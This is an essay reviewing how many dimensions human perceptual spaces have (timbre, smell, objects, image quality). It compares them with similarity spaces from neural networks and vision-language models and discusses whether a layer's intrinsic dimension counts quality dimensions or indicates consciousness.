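Timbre distinguishes a clarinet from a trumpet when both play the same note equally loudly. In 1977, John Grey had listeners rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 16 instrument tones, which he had matched in pitch, loudness and duration. MDS gave three axes. One reflected how a tone's energy divides between low and high frequencies, and the other two described how the tone develops over time. In 2013, Taffeta Elliott and colleagues needed five axes for 42 orchestral tones.

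Stephen McAdams and colleagues also reported three axes in 1995, for 18 synthesized tones, but they allowed each tone a "specificity" as well:

$$d_{ij}^2=\sum_{r=1}^{3}(x_{ir}-x_{jr})^2+s_i+s_j$$

Here x_ir is the position of tone i on axis r, and s_i is the specificity of tone i. By Pythagoras's theorem, this specificity has the same effect as moving the tone a distance √s_i along an axis that no other tone uses. A strict embedding dimension would include these extra axes, but the published count of three excludes them.

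For smell, estimates of dimension differ even when researchers use the same data. Andrew Dravnieks's 1985 odor atlas records how well 146 descriptors, such as "fruity", fit each of more than a hundred odors. Alexei Koulakov and colleagues argued in 2011 that the odors lie near a curved two-dimensional surface, which accounts for more than half of the variance in the ratings. In 2013, Jason Castro and colleagues got ten dimensions by describing each odor as a sum of a few basic profiles, with no negative amounts. Both results could be right, since a curved two-dimensional surface can extend along ten straight axes.

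Smell is harder to measure than color because researchers have no agreed set of variables for describing odors. An experimenter can vary a light's power at every wavelength and know that nothing relevant to its color has been left out. But a list of a molecule's atoms and bonds can leave out something that affects its smell. The two mirror-image forms of carvone have the same atoms and bonds, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. People also have around 400 types of working smell receptor, compared with three types of cone, so the receptor count sets only a very loose upper limit on the number of dimensions of smell.

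The number of dimensions found therefore depends heavily on which odors are tested. A set of mostly fruity smells could miss a dimension that separates sulfurous smells from the rest, just as a set of equally light hues misses lightness. With color, an experimenter can notice the omission because lightness is a known variable. The descriptors also limit the result, because ratings can't capture a difference that none of the 146 terms describes.

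The number of odors people can discriminate doesn't determine how many dimensions odor space has. A trillion odors could form a grid with a million steps along each of two axes or ten steps along each of twelve. The well-known estimate of more than a trillion is also disputed. Caroline Bushdid and colleagues based it in 2014 on mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 ingredients drawn from 128 molecules, and *On the dimensionality of odor space* traces the figure to a faulty extrapolation from the small sample.

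### Everyday objects

The best-known count of dimensions for objects is 49, which Martin Hebart and colleagues published in 2020. *Similarity as a Window on the Dimensions of Object Representation* (Love and Roads, 2021) says it was based on 1.5 million judgments. Participants saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. *How the mind sees the world* points out that this task doesn't make people describe objects along dimensions chosen in advance. The study covered 1,854 kinds of object, with one photograph of each. These form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the researchers sampled roughly one in 700 and relied on the space having far fewer dimensions than there were objects.

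Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, had introduced the approach. They gave each object a list of weights, none of them negative, on a set of dimensions. The similarity s_ij of two objects is the product of their weights on each dimension, added up over the dimensions. The model turns three such similarities into a probability that k is the odd one out:

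$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Suppose a dog and a cow have a similarity of 3 because both have high weights on an animal dimension, and a car has a similarity of 1 to each. The model predicts that people will pick the car as the odd one out 79% of the time. Fitting starts with more dimensions than needed and penalizes large weights, so a dimension remains only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty.

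More judgments led to more dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how Hebart and colleagues later collected 4.7 million judgments, fitted 72 models from random starting points, and chose the most reliable one, which had 66 dimensions. Their extrapolation leveled off at about 67.5 dimensions. Hebart still described the original 49 as "largely sufficient" in *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* (2025). Both can be true if the added dimensions are minor and only a larger data set could reveal them.

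The leveling off applies only to these photographs. More judgments about them would add little, but new photographs might add dimensions. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives the example of a set whose only apple is red, so the data don't show how a green one would compare.

Materials and faces fall between color and objects in number of dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for judgments of material similarity. For faces, *An empirical estimate of the dimensionality of face space* uses a method much closer to the nearest-neighbor estimators for networks. It divides the distance between a face and its nearest neighbor by the distance between a randomly chosen pair, both measured in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). This ratio approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The measured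 ratio was 0.76, which implies 7 to 12 dimensions.

| Stimuli | Task | Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 instrument tones | Rate pairs | MDS | 3 |
| 42 orchestral tones | Rate pairs | MDS | 5 |
| Odors in the Dravnieks atlas | Rate odors on 146 descriptors | Curved surface | 2 |
| Odors in the Dravnieks atlas | Rate odors on 146 descriptors | Non-negative factors | 10 |
| Faces | Discriminate pairs | Nearest-neighbor ratio | 7 to 12 |
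| Materials | Judge similarity | Non-negative weights | 36 |
| 1,854 objects | Odd one out, 1.5 million judgments | Non-negative weights | 49 |
| 1,854 objects | Odd one out, 4.7 million judgments | Non-negative weights | 66 |

### What moves a count

In *The dimensions of dimensionality* (2024), Brett Roads and Bradley Love argue that the properties of an inferred space depend on the procedure used to infer it, so the dimension counts of different spaces may not be comparable. The counts in the table come from different procedures. MDS allows positions on both sides of zero, so light and dark can be opposite ends of one axis. The method used for the object counts doesn't allow negative weights, so the same contrast usually takes two dimensions, one for light things and one for dark things. If applied to color patches, this method could easily return more than three dimensions. The gap between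 66 dimensions for objects and three for color is therefore partly due to method, although objects do differ from one another in many more ways than color patches do.

Even within one method, researchers have to decide how many dimensions to use. Too few can merge distinct properties, and too many can split one property or fit noise. With MDS, researchers commonly plot the remaining error against the number of dimensions and look for a bend in the curve, but there may not be one. In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead hide some of the similarities, fit the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and choose the number that best predicts the hidden ones.

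Testing models on hidden similarities can overestimate the number of dimensions. Similarities depend on one another, so when enough are visible, they largely determine the hidden ones. Predicting the hidden ones then doesn't test the model on anything new, and models with too many dimensions can score well. Mahner, Lam and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding so many similarities in each fit that the visible ones can't determine the rest. In simulations, their procedure recovered the true number of dimensions more accurately than two common alternatives, one of which looks for the bend.

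On real data, the same procedure gave between 2 and 268 dimensions. The datasets included people's similarity judgments, word associations, brain recordings and the activations of a CLIP model. One of the smaller sets had 92 images, while the word associations covered 8,647 words. Because the sets differed in kind as well as size, the range doesn't show how much adding items changes the result. The number of items does limit how many dimensions MDS can find, as it does for PCA. Variety in the data also matters. An essay in The Transmitter notes that activity in the motor cortex appears to have more dimensions when researchers record a broad range of movements than when they record only simple reaching.

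The effect of the task is more disputed. *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning* holds that the dimension depends on the stimuli and how the subject perceives them, not on the task. Some brain-imaging results suggest otherwise. *Estimating the functional dimensionality of neural representations* examined a brain area involved in recognizing objects. The estimate was about 3 dimensions for a categorization problem that required attention to one feature and about 5 for a problem that required attention to two, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

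The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a task can change what people attend to and therefore what they perceive. Ennis and Zaidi's observers produced different geometries for the same colors when given different instructions. It seems safest to treat a fitted number of dimensions as describing the people, items and task together.

### Rocks

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) gave several vision-language models a similarity-rating task that people had already done. The models rated every pair from 360 photographs of rocks (64,620 pairs) on a scale from 1 to 9. CLIP models and ordinary image classifiers can't give ratings, so the researchers used distances between their activations instead. They then applied nonmetric multidimensional scaling (MDS).

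The human space and all the main model spaces had eight dimensions because researchers chose that number for both, so the match isn't a finding. Nosofsky and colleagues chose eight for people in 2018, based on how well the map fitted and how easily they could interpret its axes. Sanders and colleagues then used eight for the models so that they could compare the axes one by one. They rotated, shifted and stretched each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then correlated the rocks' positions in the two maps on each axis.

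| Model | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| CLIP (EVA02-E/14-plus) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

Rotation can raise the models' correlations only a little. With 360 rocks, even the best weighted sum of eight unrelated axes would typically correlate with a human axis at only about 0.15. The high correlations for lightness, grain size and shininess therefore reflect real agreement, but CLIP and ResNet-50 did no better on hue than unrelated axes could.

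GPT-4o's low score for hue depended on the number of axes in its map. When Sanders and colleagues used ten axes instead of eight and rotated the map onto the human one, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Two extra axes add far too little flexibility to explain that increase. GPT-4o's ratings already contained information about hue, but the eight-axis map left most of it out. Using the same number of axes for people and models can therefore make a dimension look absent from a model when it just influences the model's judgments less than people's.

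The model maps also predicted how people sort rocks. Sanders and colleagues used a standard model of categorization, in which a person assigns a rock to the category whose known examples it most resembles. Distances from GPT-4o's map explained 89.5% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for the human map. GPT-4o's advantage may come from cleaner data, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings. After the researchers added five rated attributes and let the weights of all the dimensions vary, the figures were 92.8% for GPT-4o's map and 92.1% for the human map. The improvement for the human map suggests that people use more than its eight dimensions when they classify rocks.

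### Objects in people and networks

*Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used a fitting procedure to find the number of dimensions for both people and VGG-16, an image classifier. The human data were the 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments. Mahner and colleagues simulated the same task for VGG-16 by using activations in the layer before the output to compute how similar each pair of images in a triplet was. The image left out of the most similar pair was the odd one out.

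The result was 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human figure differs from the earlier 66 because the researchers used a different fitting method, VICE. *VICE* (2022) reports that this method gives more reproducible dimensions than the older one, and that the number of dimensions it selects varies less between runs.

The dimensions themselves matched much less closely than their counts did. Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. The network had a larger share of visual dimensions, such as "round", "green" and "stringy", and of mixed ones, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same bias. Some network dimensions only approximated their human counterparts in the direct comparison, even though their highest-scoring images had made them look like human ones.

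Another reason to give little weight to the closeness of 68 and 70 is that the two counts came from different sets of photographs, although the method was the same. VGG-16's count came from 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 for each kind of object, whereas people saw one photograph of each. More judgments raised the human count from 49 to 66, and more varied photographs might have raised it further.

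The count of 70 is also not the intrinsic dimension of VGG-16's activations. Using nearest neighbors, Ansuini and colleagues estimated no more than 24 intrinsic dimensions at the output of such classifiers. Their inputs were different, but non-negative weights would tend to give a higher count even on the same images, for the reasons above. People's object space could likewise have far fewer than 68 intrinsic dimensions.

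Language models have given similar numbers of dimensions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments of the 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, a text model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They represented each model's judgments with 66 dimensions, the same number used for people. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and the models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one. Again, the alignment is more informative than the number of dimensions, since the human number changes with the method.

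### Image quality

Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, count dimensions differently, and only for people. Their data come from experiments in which people chose which of two alternatives was closer to a reference image. Because a person's response to the same image varies over time, their model represents each image as a cloud of possible positions in a space of N dimensions. On each trial, the model draws one position for each of the three images and picks the alternative nearer to the reference.

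The researchers modeled the average position of an image as a weighted sum of a network's features, with the weights fit to people's choices. They mostly used CORnet-S, a network whose four stages resemble successive visual areas of the primate brain. N describes the human judgments rather than the network, and there is no separate count for CORnet-S to compare it with.

Prediction improves as the number of dimensions, N, grows and then levels off. Zhao and colleagues report the smallest N that reaches 95% of the model's best performance above chance. With features from all four stages, the best accuracy on one data set was 85.9%. Chance is 50%, so the threshold was 50% plus 95% of 35.9 percentage points, or about 84.1%, and reaching it took 96 dimensions. This method could easily miss a dimension that mattered in only a few trials, so the result is closer to an effective dimension than to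 a complete count.

On two data sets of distorted images, with blur, noise or compression, the count was between 2 and 14, depending on the features. When the researchers fitted only two dimensions to one of these sets, the first seemed to capture texture and the second color. The data set that needed 96 dimensions contains images from a text-to-image generator, which differ in content as well as appearance. The count for that set depended heavily on the features:

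| Features | Accuracy on generated images | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local contrast only | 70.3% | 7 |
| First stage of CORnet-S | 74.7% | 8 |
| Second stage | 79.3% | 14 |
| Third stage | 85.5% | 48 |
| Fourth stage | 85.3% | 96 |

A model that lacks the relevant information levels off early, at a lower accuracy, so the low counts at the top don't show that people use only seven or eight dimensions. The last two stages predict almost equally well but need 48 and 96 dimensions, so the choice of features can double the count without any change in the human data. This may be partly because a weighted sum can't straighten out a curved set of features, and a property that one stage represents along a single axis may need several axes in the next.

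Zhao and colleagues conclude that people construct different perceptual spaces for different tasks. But people made much the same kind of choice in all three data sets, which differed mainly in their images. The results fit equally well with people using a single large space, with the distorted images varying in only a small part of it.

### Is "animal-related" a quality?

Some object dimensions are plausible quality dimensions. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions* classifies "red" and "round" as perceptual and "animal-related" as conceptual. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* similarly distinguishes dimensions strongly linked to visual features, such as "colorful", from functional or contextual ones, such as "childhood-related".

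One can still argue that "animal-related" belongs in a quality space. The dimension comes from people's judgments of how similar pictures are, which is how Fleming and Shea build quality spaces, and it helps predict those judgments just as lightness does for color. Animals also tend to look alike, with fur, limbs and rounded outlines, and people usually see at a glance that something is an animal. If a quality space only records how alike things seem, there is no obvious reason to leave this dimension out.

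The case against treating these dimensions as visual qualities is stronger. The odd-one-out task lets people use anything they know about the objects. Someone may group a teddy bear with a crib because both belong to childhood, even though they look different. ChatGPT-3.5 is also a text model, so it could produce an orderly space of objects without any visual experience of them, and the dimensions it learns from words alone need not be ways in which the objects look different.

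JNDs give a further reason for doubt. An experimenter can lighten a patch until a person just notices, without changing its hue or saturation. Nobody can make a photograph slightly more animal-related without changing its colors, shapes or textures, so any change a person noticed would be in one of those. On Rosenthal's account, which builds quality spaces only from JNDs, "animal-related" would therefore be a concept that people apply to what they see. "Red" passes this test, and so does "round", as part of visible shape.

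A third possibility is that a space is the wrong way to describe some of the data. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* criticizes psychology's heavy reliance on models that treat similarity as distance, because their structure limits what they can capture. This criticism applies more to objects than to patches, since people can compare a teddy bear with a crib in one respect and with a dog in another.

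Experts rated most of the 68 human dimensions as semantic, so the object space must have far fewer than 68 visual qualities. More of VGG-16's 70 dimensions concern appearance, but this doesn't mean the network has more visual qualities than people do. When people judge objects, they can ignore visual differences that they see perfectly well, because what an object is usually matters more to their choice.

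## Does intrinsic dimension give the number of a network's quality dimensions?

To get from a layer's intrinsic dimension to a number of quality dimensions, one needs three premises:

1. The pattern of distances between a layer's activations is the network's quality space.
2. Each independent way in which the activations vary is a quality dimension.
3. An estimate of intrinsic dimension counts these ways.

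If all three premises are true, a layer with an estimated dimension of 20 has 20 quality dimensions. These estimates are often wrong, but even if they were exact, the other two premises would still need support.

### The best case for the inference

The inference has a respectable precedent in neuroscience. Fleming and Shea start from the claim that distances between patterns of brain activity explain how alike two experiences seem. They cite a study of 118 pictures of objects, in which similarity in color, shape and function was associated with activity in different parts of the visual cortex. They also note that the early layers of vision networks arrange stimuli much as some visual areas of the brain do. If distances between brain states explain a person's quality space, distances between activations seem to be the natural counterpart for a network.

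On Rosenthal's theory, as Berger and Brown explain it, a creature's mental states must vary at least as finely as the properties it can tell apart. Similarly, if a network gives different answers to a red patch and an orange one, the two patches must produce different activations in every layer that the answer passes through.

Intrinsic dimension also suits this purpose better than other ways of counting dimensions. It is local, like a count of just noticeable differences (JNDs), and bends in the manifold don't change it. It requires no verbal report, which Rosenthal considers an advantage of his own method, since animals can learn to respond differently to two stimuli but can't rate how similar they are.

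The inference would give the right answer under favorable conditions. Suppose a researcher shows a network uniform patches that vary in hue, saturation and lightness, samples them densely, and finds an intrinsic dimension of three in a layer that all later layers depend on. If a small change in any of the three directions changes the network's answers about color, three is a good count of its color dimensions. Most published estimates come from much less controlled conditions.

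### Is a layer's geometry a quality space?

Kleiner questions the neuroscientific model itself. He argues that nobody has justified the expectation, held by many researchers, that a structure-preserving map runs from experience to the brain. Under such a map, two qualities are related in the same way as the brain states behind them. He gives the example of a computer game, whose code defines the scene on the screen without resembling it. A network could likewise tell colors apart in an orderly way even if the distances in one of its layers followed a different order.

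Kleiner adds that a claim of matching structure is empty unless we know both structures independently. If we know only one, we can always define the other to match it. Researchers do this if they measure the distances between a layer's activations and call the result the network's quality space, so no evidence could count against their claim. With people, researchers can compare brain recordings with the structure they get from judgments and discriminations. They can test a claim about a network in the same way if they also record its similarity ratings or its confusions between stimuli, and check whether these follow the distances in the layer.

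Some layers would probably fail this test. Fleming and Shea describe how researchers can tell which color a person is looking at from activity in either of two visual areas of the brain, V1 and V4, but only the activity patterns in V4 reflect the color quality space. An area can therefore carry information about color without arranging colors as people experience them. Similarly, even if a classifier can read color from a network's layer, the distances in that layer may not be color similarities for the network.

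The estimated dimension also varies across a network's layers. In the largest iGPT model, it peaked at about 32 and then fell to about 22, and the premise gives no reason to prefer either figure. Human counts mostly avoid this problem because they describe the responses of a whole person. For example, color-matching experiments count the primaries a person needs to match colors, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a brain area.

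Berger and Brown raise a different doubt by distinguishing mental qualities from states that only carry information. Cells in the retina detect edges, but we may not want to say that the retina has mental qualities. On their account, a qualitative state belongs to the whole creature and is closely connected with the rest of its mental life, for example by causing thoughts about what the creature perceives. A layer's activations might be more like states of the retina, and their intrinsic dimension wouldn't help us decide whether they are.

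### A layer with 23 dimensions

The premise that every independent variation is a quality dimension fails in a simple example. Suppose a layer of width 1,000 receives photographs of one object against many backgrounds. It has three coordinates for the object's color and 20 for the texture and layout of the background. Its activations are

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{3}c_i\,a_i+\sum_{j=1}^{20}u_j\,b_j$$

where the c's are the color coordinates, the u's are the background coordinates, and the a's and b's are 23 perpendicular directions of length one. If all the coordinates vary continuously and independently, the intrinsic dimension is 23.

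Now suppose nothing downstream uses the background. The next layer begins by multiplying h by a table of weights W, and each background direction gives zero when multiplied by W. What remains is

$$Wh=\sum_{i=1}^{3}c_i\,Wa_i$$

Two photographs in which the object has the same color now produce identical outputs, whatever the background. The network distinguishes colors along only three dimensions, even though its layer varies along 23.

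The 20 unread coordinates also account for most of the distance between photographs. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two random photographs is 46, of which color contributes 6 and the background 40. Two photographs of an identical red object against different backgrounds will often be farther apart than photographs of a red and a blue object against the same background. The layer's distances are therefore a poor measure of color similarity, which also counts against the first premise.

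A researcher could find the three relevant directions by shifting the activations slightly along each of the 23 and recording whether the output changes. The number of independent directions that affect the output, called the rank in linear algebra, is three here. If the network also used five of the background coordinates to answer questions about texture, the rank would rise to eight, but only three of those directions would concern color.

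The example is extreme, since real networks seldom ignore a direction completely. The researcher would therefore need a threshold for how large an effect on the output must be to count, and the rank would depend on that threshold. Recanatesi and colleagues' argument about training noise also suggests that training tends to shrink unused variation. Still, a layer's activity can vary a lot along a direction that barely affects what the network does, and intrinsic dimension doesn't distinguish such directions from important ones.

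### Which differences count?

Rosenthal would count only differences that serve perceptual discrimination as qualities, so he would exclude the 20 unread coordinates. He would accept any sign that a perceiver registers a difference, including a forced guess or an effect on a later response, but the perceiver itself has to respond differently. Training a separate classifier to read the background coordinates from the layer wouldn't meet this requirement, because the classifier would make the discrimination instead of the original network.

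This criterion can give a very low count. Suppose a network's only output is the probability that a patch is a warm color. The output is a single number, so the network's discriminations vary along only one dimension, even if an early layer preserves hue, saturation and lightness perfectly. Retraining the last layer to name colors could raise the count to three without changing the earlier layers.

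Applying Rosenthal's method to a network also requires a notion of gradual change in the stimulus. Kleiner points out that "varying a stimulus until a difference appears" makes sense only if we know which stimuli are next to each other, and that different choices give different quality spaces. When he raised this with Rosenthal, Rosenthal replied that there is only one physical arrangement of stimuli and that we should use it. Physics provides such an arrangement for lights, at least in theory, but the method can't be applied to a language model's text input because there is no series of ever smaller changes between one word and another.

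Those who build quality spaces from judged similarity would also ignore the unread coordinates, since these cannot affect the network's judgments. But they might count more than three dimensions, because multidimensional scaling (MDS) could need extra axes to fit the network's ratings if those ratings showed diminishing returns. Kleiner doubts that such axes belong to the qualities. In Clark's version of the method, the judgments establish only which pairs of colors are more alike than others. MDS then places the colors in a continuous space with exact distances and infinitely many additional points. Kleiner sees no justification for this step except mathematical convenience.

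For Fleming and Shea, it matters which processes use the similarity structure. They compare three kinds of theory of consciousness, which give different results when applied to the example:

- **Localist theories** explain experience by activity within sensory systems. If a layer could meet their other requirements, all 23 coordinates might shape its experiences, because the theories explain a quality by its location in the local activity space.
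- **Full-content theories** require another system to represent the sensory information again, in full. Rosenthal's theory of consciousness is of this kind, and so is Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts information widely. At most the three color coordinates could count, and only if such a system copied them.
- **Lean theories** also require a further process, but it doesn't have to copy the content. A mechanism might check how reliable a sensory state is and then let the whole state through. If it based its decision on the color coordinates alone, all 23 might still count.

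On a full-content theory, the number of quality dimensions could also change with the task. Fleming and Shea report that the prefrontal cortex, where many such theories locate the second representation, can stretch or compress its code for a feature depending on whether the feature is relevant. Sensory areas don't do this in the same way. The number of dimensions might therefore stay stable in a person's sensory areas but vary in their prefrontal cortex. Fleming and Shea leave open whether the experience changes too.

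Views also differ on how much of a quality space affects any one experience. On one view, people experience only the relations between qualities that are present. Three color patches seen together have three pairwise relations, which always fit in a plane if the distances obey ordinary geometry. On the other view, the whole space affects every experience, so removing even a distant part of it would change what red is like. A dimension count describes the range of possible experiences on both views, but missing dimensions would affect the experience of a single red patch only on the second.

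### Rosenthal's objection to introspective judgments

Rosenthal distrusts quality spaces built from judgments because we have no independent way to check introspection. An experimenter can show the same patch twice but can't make sure it produces the same mental quality both times. Apart from what people report, the only evidence about their qualities is what they can discriminate. Any test of introspective reports would therefore rely on discrimination, the method Rosenthal already prefers.

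Rosenthal also argues that introspection misses real differences. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, people judged whether neighboring color patches were the same. Some patches differed by less than people could consciously notice. When people judged two patches the same, they adjusted a colored disk to match them. Their settings changed more or less steadily with the patches' wavelengths, even across pairs they had called identical. Rosenthal infers that they had registered differences that their judgments missed.

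One reply draws on Fleming and Shea, who define a quality space by the similarity of experiences but add that the standard method is to ask people about the stimuli. Someone who says which of two patches looks more like a third is making a perceptual judgment about the patches, and the experimenter controls the patches as fully as the stimuli in a JND test. Rosenthal himself allows that one could apply MDS to physical samples and then extrapolate to mental qualities.

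Raffman's result also matters more for the precision of the dimensions than for their number. If people overlook differences smaller than a JND, their judgments are slightly imprecise. A dimension such as lightness spans many JNDs, so the judgments would still reveal it. They could miss a dimension only if people ignored large differences along it, for example because the instructions drew their attention elsewhere.

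Even with this reply, some questions about similarity have no clear answer, and Ennis and Zaidi's observers answered differently when the instructions changed. Similarity judgments are therefore reliable only for a stated task.

Clark considered a method from the philosopher W. V. Quine for measuring similarity without judgments. An experimenter trains an animal to respond to stimulus A and then presents B and C. If the response carries over to B but not to C, A is more similar to B than to C. One could run the same test on a network by training it to give a new answer to one shade and checking which other shades receive that answer. Rosenthal objects that the results would almost certainly depend on which response the experimenter trained. The same could happen with a network, so one would have to repeat the test with several answers before drawing a map from the results.

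### One sense or everything at once

Intrinsic dimension combines all the variation in a set of inputs, whereas human color experiments vary only color. Removing the irrelevant variation would not fully solve this problem, because the same quality space can appear many times in one image.

Suppose each image shows ten squares whose colors vary independently in hue, saturation and lightness. Specifying an image takes 30 numbers, so a layer that preserves all the colors has an intrinsic dimension of 30. A person looking at the squares still sees ten colors in a three-dimensional color space. The 30 dimensions give the amount of color information in the image, and an eleventh square would raise the intrinsic dimension to 33 without adding a new way for colors to differ.

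The total also doesn't show how to divide the dimensions among quality spaces. A total of 23 might be three for color and 20 for texture, or three for the color of each of seven regions and two for an object's position. Researchers who study people often separate these aspects before comparing anything. The study of 118 objects, for example, related color, shape and function to brain activity separately.

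One way to decide whether two properties, such as color and size, belong together is Fleming and Shea's test of whether people can consistently compare them. Rosenthal has a test for separating whole senses that doesn't rely on how seeing and hearing feel. Two stimuli are one just noticeable difference apart only if moving them physically closer would make them indistinguishable. Nobody can make a sound indistinguishable from a color, so the two belong to different senses.

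Either test could help divide up a network's responses, but both need responses to specific stimuli, which an intrinsic dimension doesn't record. An experimenter can also vary one property while holding the others fixed, which gives a dimension for that property alone. This works well for color, whose physical causes are known. For a network trained on sounds or text, the experimenter would first have to decide which properties to vary, and that requires some idea of what the network's quality dimensions might be.

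### Intrinsic dimension as an upper limit

A weaker claim is that a network can't have more quality dimensions than a layer has intrinsic dimensions. The 23-dimension example is consistent with this, since three is less than 23. The claim can also be proved if the network's qualities depend only on the state h of one layer, so that each quality is q = f(h), and if f is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer's result about network layers then applies to f as well, so the intrinsic dimension of the qualities can't exceed that of the layer's activations.

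This argument avoids Kleiner's objection because f doesn't have to preserve similarity. The function can squeeze some directions, stretch others and discard 20 of the 23 coordinates, as long as it always assigns the same quality to the same state and there is a limit to how much it stretches.

The limit applies to the whole state that the qualities depend on. If they also depend on a second layer that receives other information, or on a language model's activations at other tokens, the limit is set by the dimension of all these states together. Two states that each vary in three ways can together vary in six.

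In principle, f could also stretch distances without limit. If the difference between two qualities grew with the square root of the distance between activations, even for the smallest distances, f wouldn't be Lipschitz and the limit on dimension would double. A layer of dimension 23 could then have qualities with an intrinsic dimension of up to 46. The evidence for diminishing returns in human color judgments concerns larger differences, so it doesn't show that this happens.

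When f is Lipschitz, the limit applies to the number of independent ways in which qualities can vary, but not to the number of straight axes needed to map them. Chang and Carroll needed seven axes to map chips that varied in only three properties, and mapping a network's similarity ratings could likewise take more axes than its layer has intrinsic dimensions.

The limit also holds only for the inputs in the sample. A layer's activations for a set of grey patches have an intrinsic dimension of at most one, so the greys can't differ in more than one independent way. This places no limit on the qualities the network might have for reds and blues. A limit on all of a network's visual qualities would require a sample that included every kind of variation the network can register.

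An estimate of the intrinsic dimension, unlike the true value, can be lower than the number of quality dimensions. Doimo obtained an estimate of 34 for points from a 50-dimensional cube. If a network's qualities varied in 40 of those 50 directions, 34 would be too low as an upper limit. An estimator can also miss a direction along which the points barely vary, like the short side of the thin strip described earlier. A later layer could amplify that direction and use it to distinguish stimuli.

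The exact limit is useless for language models. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the models' activations have a true dimension of zero, so any qualities that depend on those activations in a Lipschitz way also have dimension zero, however many distinctions the model makes. A useful limit would have to apply at some finite scale, where the theorem does not guarantee one.

For uniform color patches, the three input values already give a better upper limit than any estimate. Conversely, if a network's responses to patches vary in three independent ways, every layer that fully determines those responses must have an intrinsic dimension of at least three. A reliable demonstration that the network discriminates colors in three independent ways therefore establishes this minimum, even if a nearest-neighbor estimate falls below it.

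### What the count implies about consciousness

On Rosenthal's account, mental qualities can occur unconsciously, so the number of quality dimensions doesn't establish anything about consciousness. In *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023), Rosenthal supports this with experiments on masking, in which a second stimulus prevents people from consciously seeing the first. In Anthony Marcel's experiments, people guessed the colors of masked stimuli with over 80% accuracy while reporting that they hadn't seen them. Liam Norman and colleagues found that a masked stimulus could affect how people processed the mask when the two matched in surface color, but not when they matched in the light their surfaces reflected at each wavelength.

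Rosenthal concludes that the unseen stimulus produced a color quality. A critic could say that the brain only processed the stimulus unconsciously, without any mental quality. Rosenthal answers that if such processing could explain unconscious discrimination, it could also explain conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would then have no role in perception. The critic might accept that some processes work in both cases but still say that qualities contribute something extra when we see consciously. But if Rosenthal is right, a system with no conscious experience of color could have a complete three-dimensional color space.

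A color meter in a paint shop can distinguish surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness, so its readings vary in three independent ways, but few people would call it conscious for that reason. Someone who denies that the meter has even unconscious qualities must give a reason other than the number of dimensions, such as its lack of the connections with thought that Berger and Brown require.

The number of dimensions in a person's conscious experience could also differ from the number in the underlying qualities. On Rosenthal's theory, a thought makes a state conscious, and Berger and Brown explain that this thought can be more or less specific. A thought that one is seeing red gives a different experience from a thought that one is seeing crimson, even if the visual state is the same. They also defend the possibility of such a thought without any visual state of red, in which case the person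 would still experience red. Counting only the visual states would miss both effects.

Brain recordings give another reason for caution. When each eye sees a different picture, conscious perception tends to switch between the two. Fleming and Shea describe recordings from monkeys in which researchers could identify both the face the animal was perceiving and the one it wasn't, with the two faces occupying different subspaces of the neural activity. Suppose each face varies in 50 ways, the number in a model of face cells that Fleming and Shea cite. If the two faces vary independently, the combined activity varies in 100 ways, but at any moment only 50 of them concern the face the animal perceives.

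Fleming and Shea use "quality space" more narrowly than Rosenthal, to mean a space of conscious experiences arranged by how similar they seem to the subject. A network without experiences would have no quality space in this sense, whatever the intrinsic dimension of its layers. One would have to establish that the network was conscious before calling its dimensions quality dimensions, so their number couldn't be evidence of consciousness. Fleming and Shea leave open whether brains arrange unconscious information in similarity spaces too, and whether conscious states have a characteristic kind of space.

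*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) derives a list of indicators, or possible signs, of consciousness from scientific theories. One indicator on the list is sparse and smooth coding that generates a quality space. In sparse coding, each stimulus activates only a small share of the units. In smooth coding, the activations change gradually as the stimulus does. This indicator comes from higher-order theories of consciousness, according to which a state becomes conscious through a further representation of it.

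The indicator doesn't require a particular number of dimensions. For example, a network could represent hue with 360 units, one for each degree of the hue circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its own hue and less strongly to hues within 10 degrees of it. Any hue then activates about 20 units, and a small change in hue shifts the activity slightly toward units for neighboring hues. This coding is sparse and smooth, and the activations form a loop with an intrinsic dimension of one.
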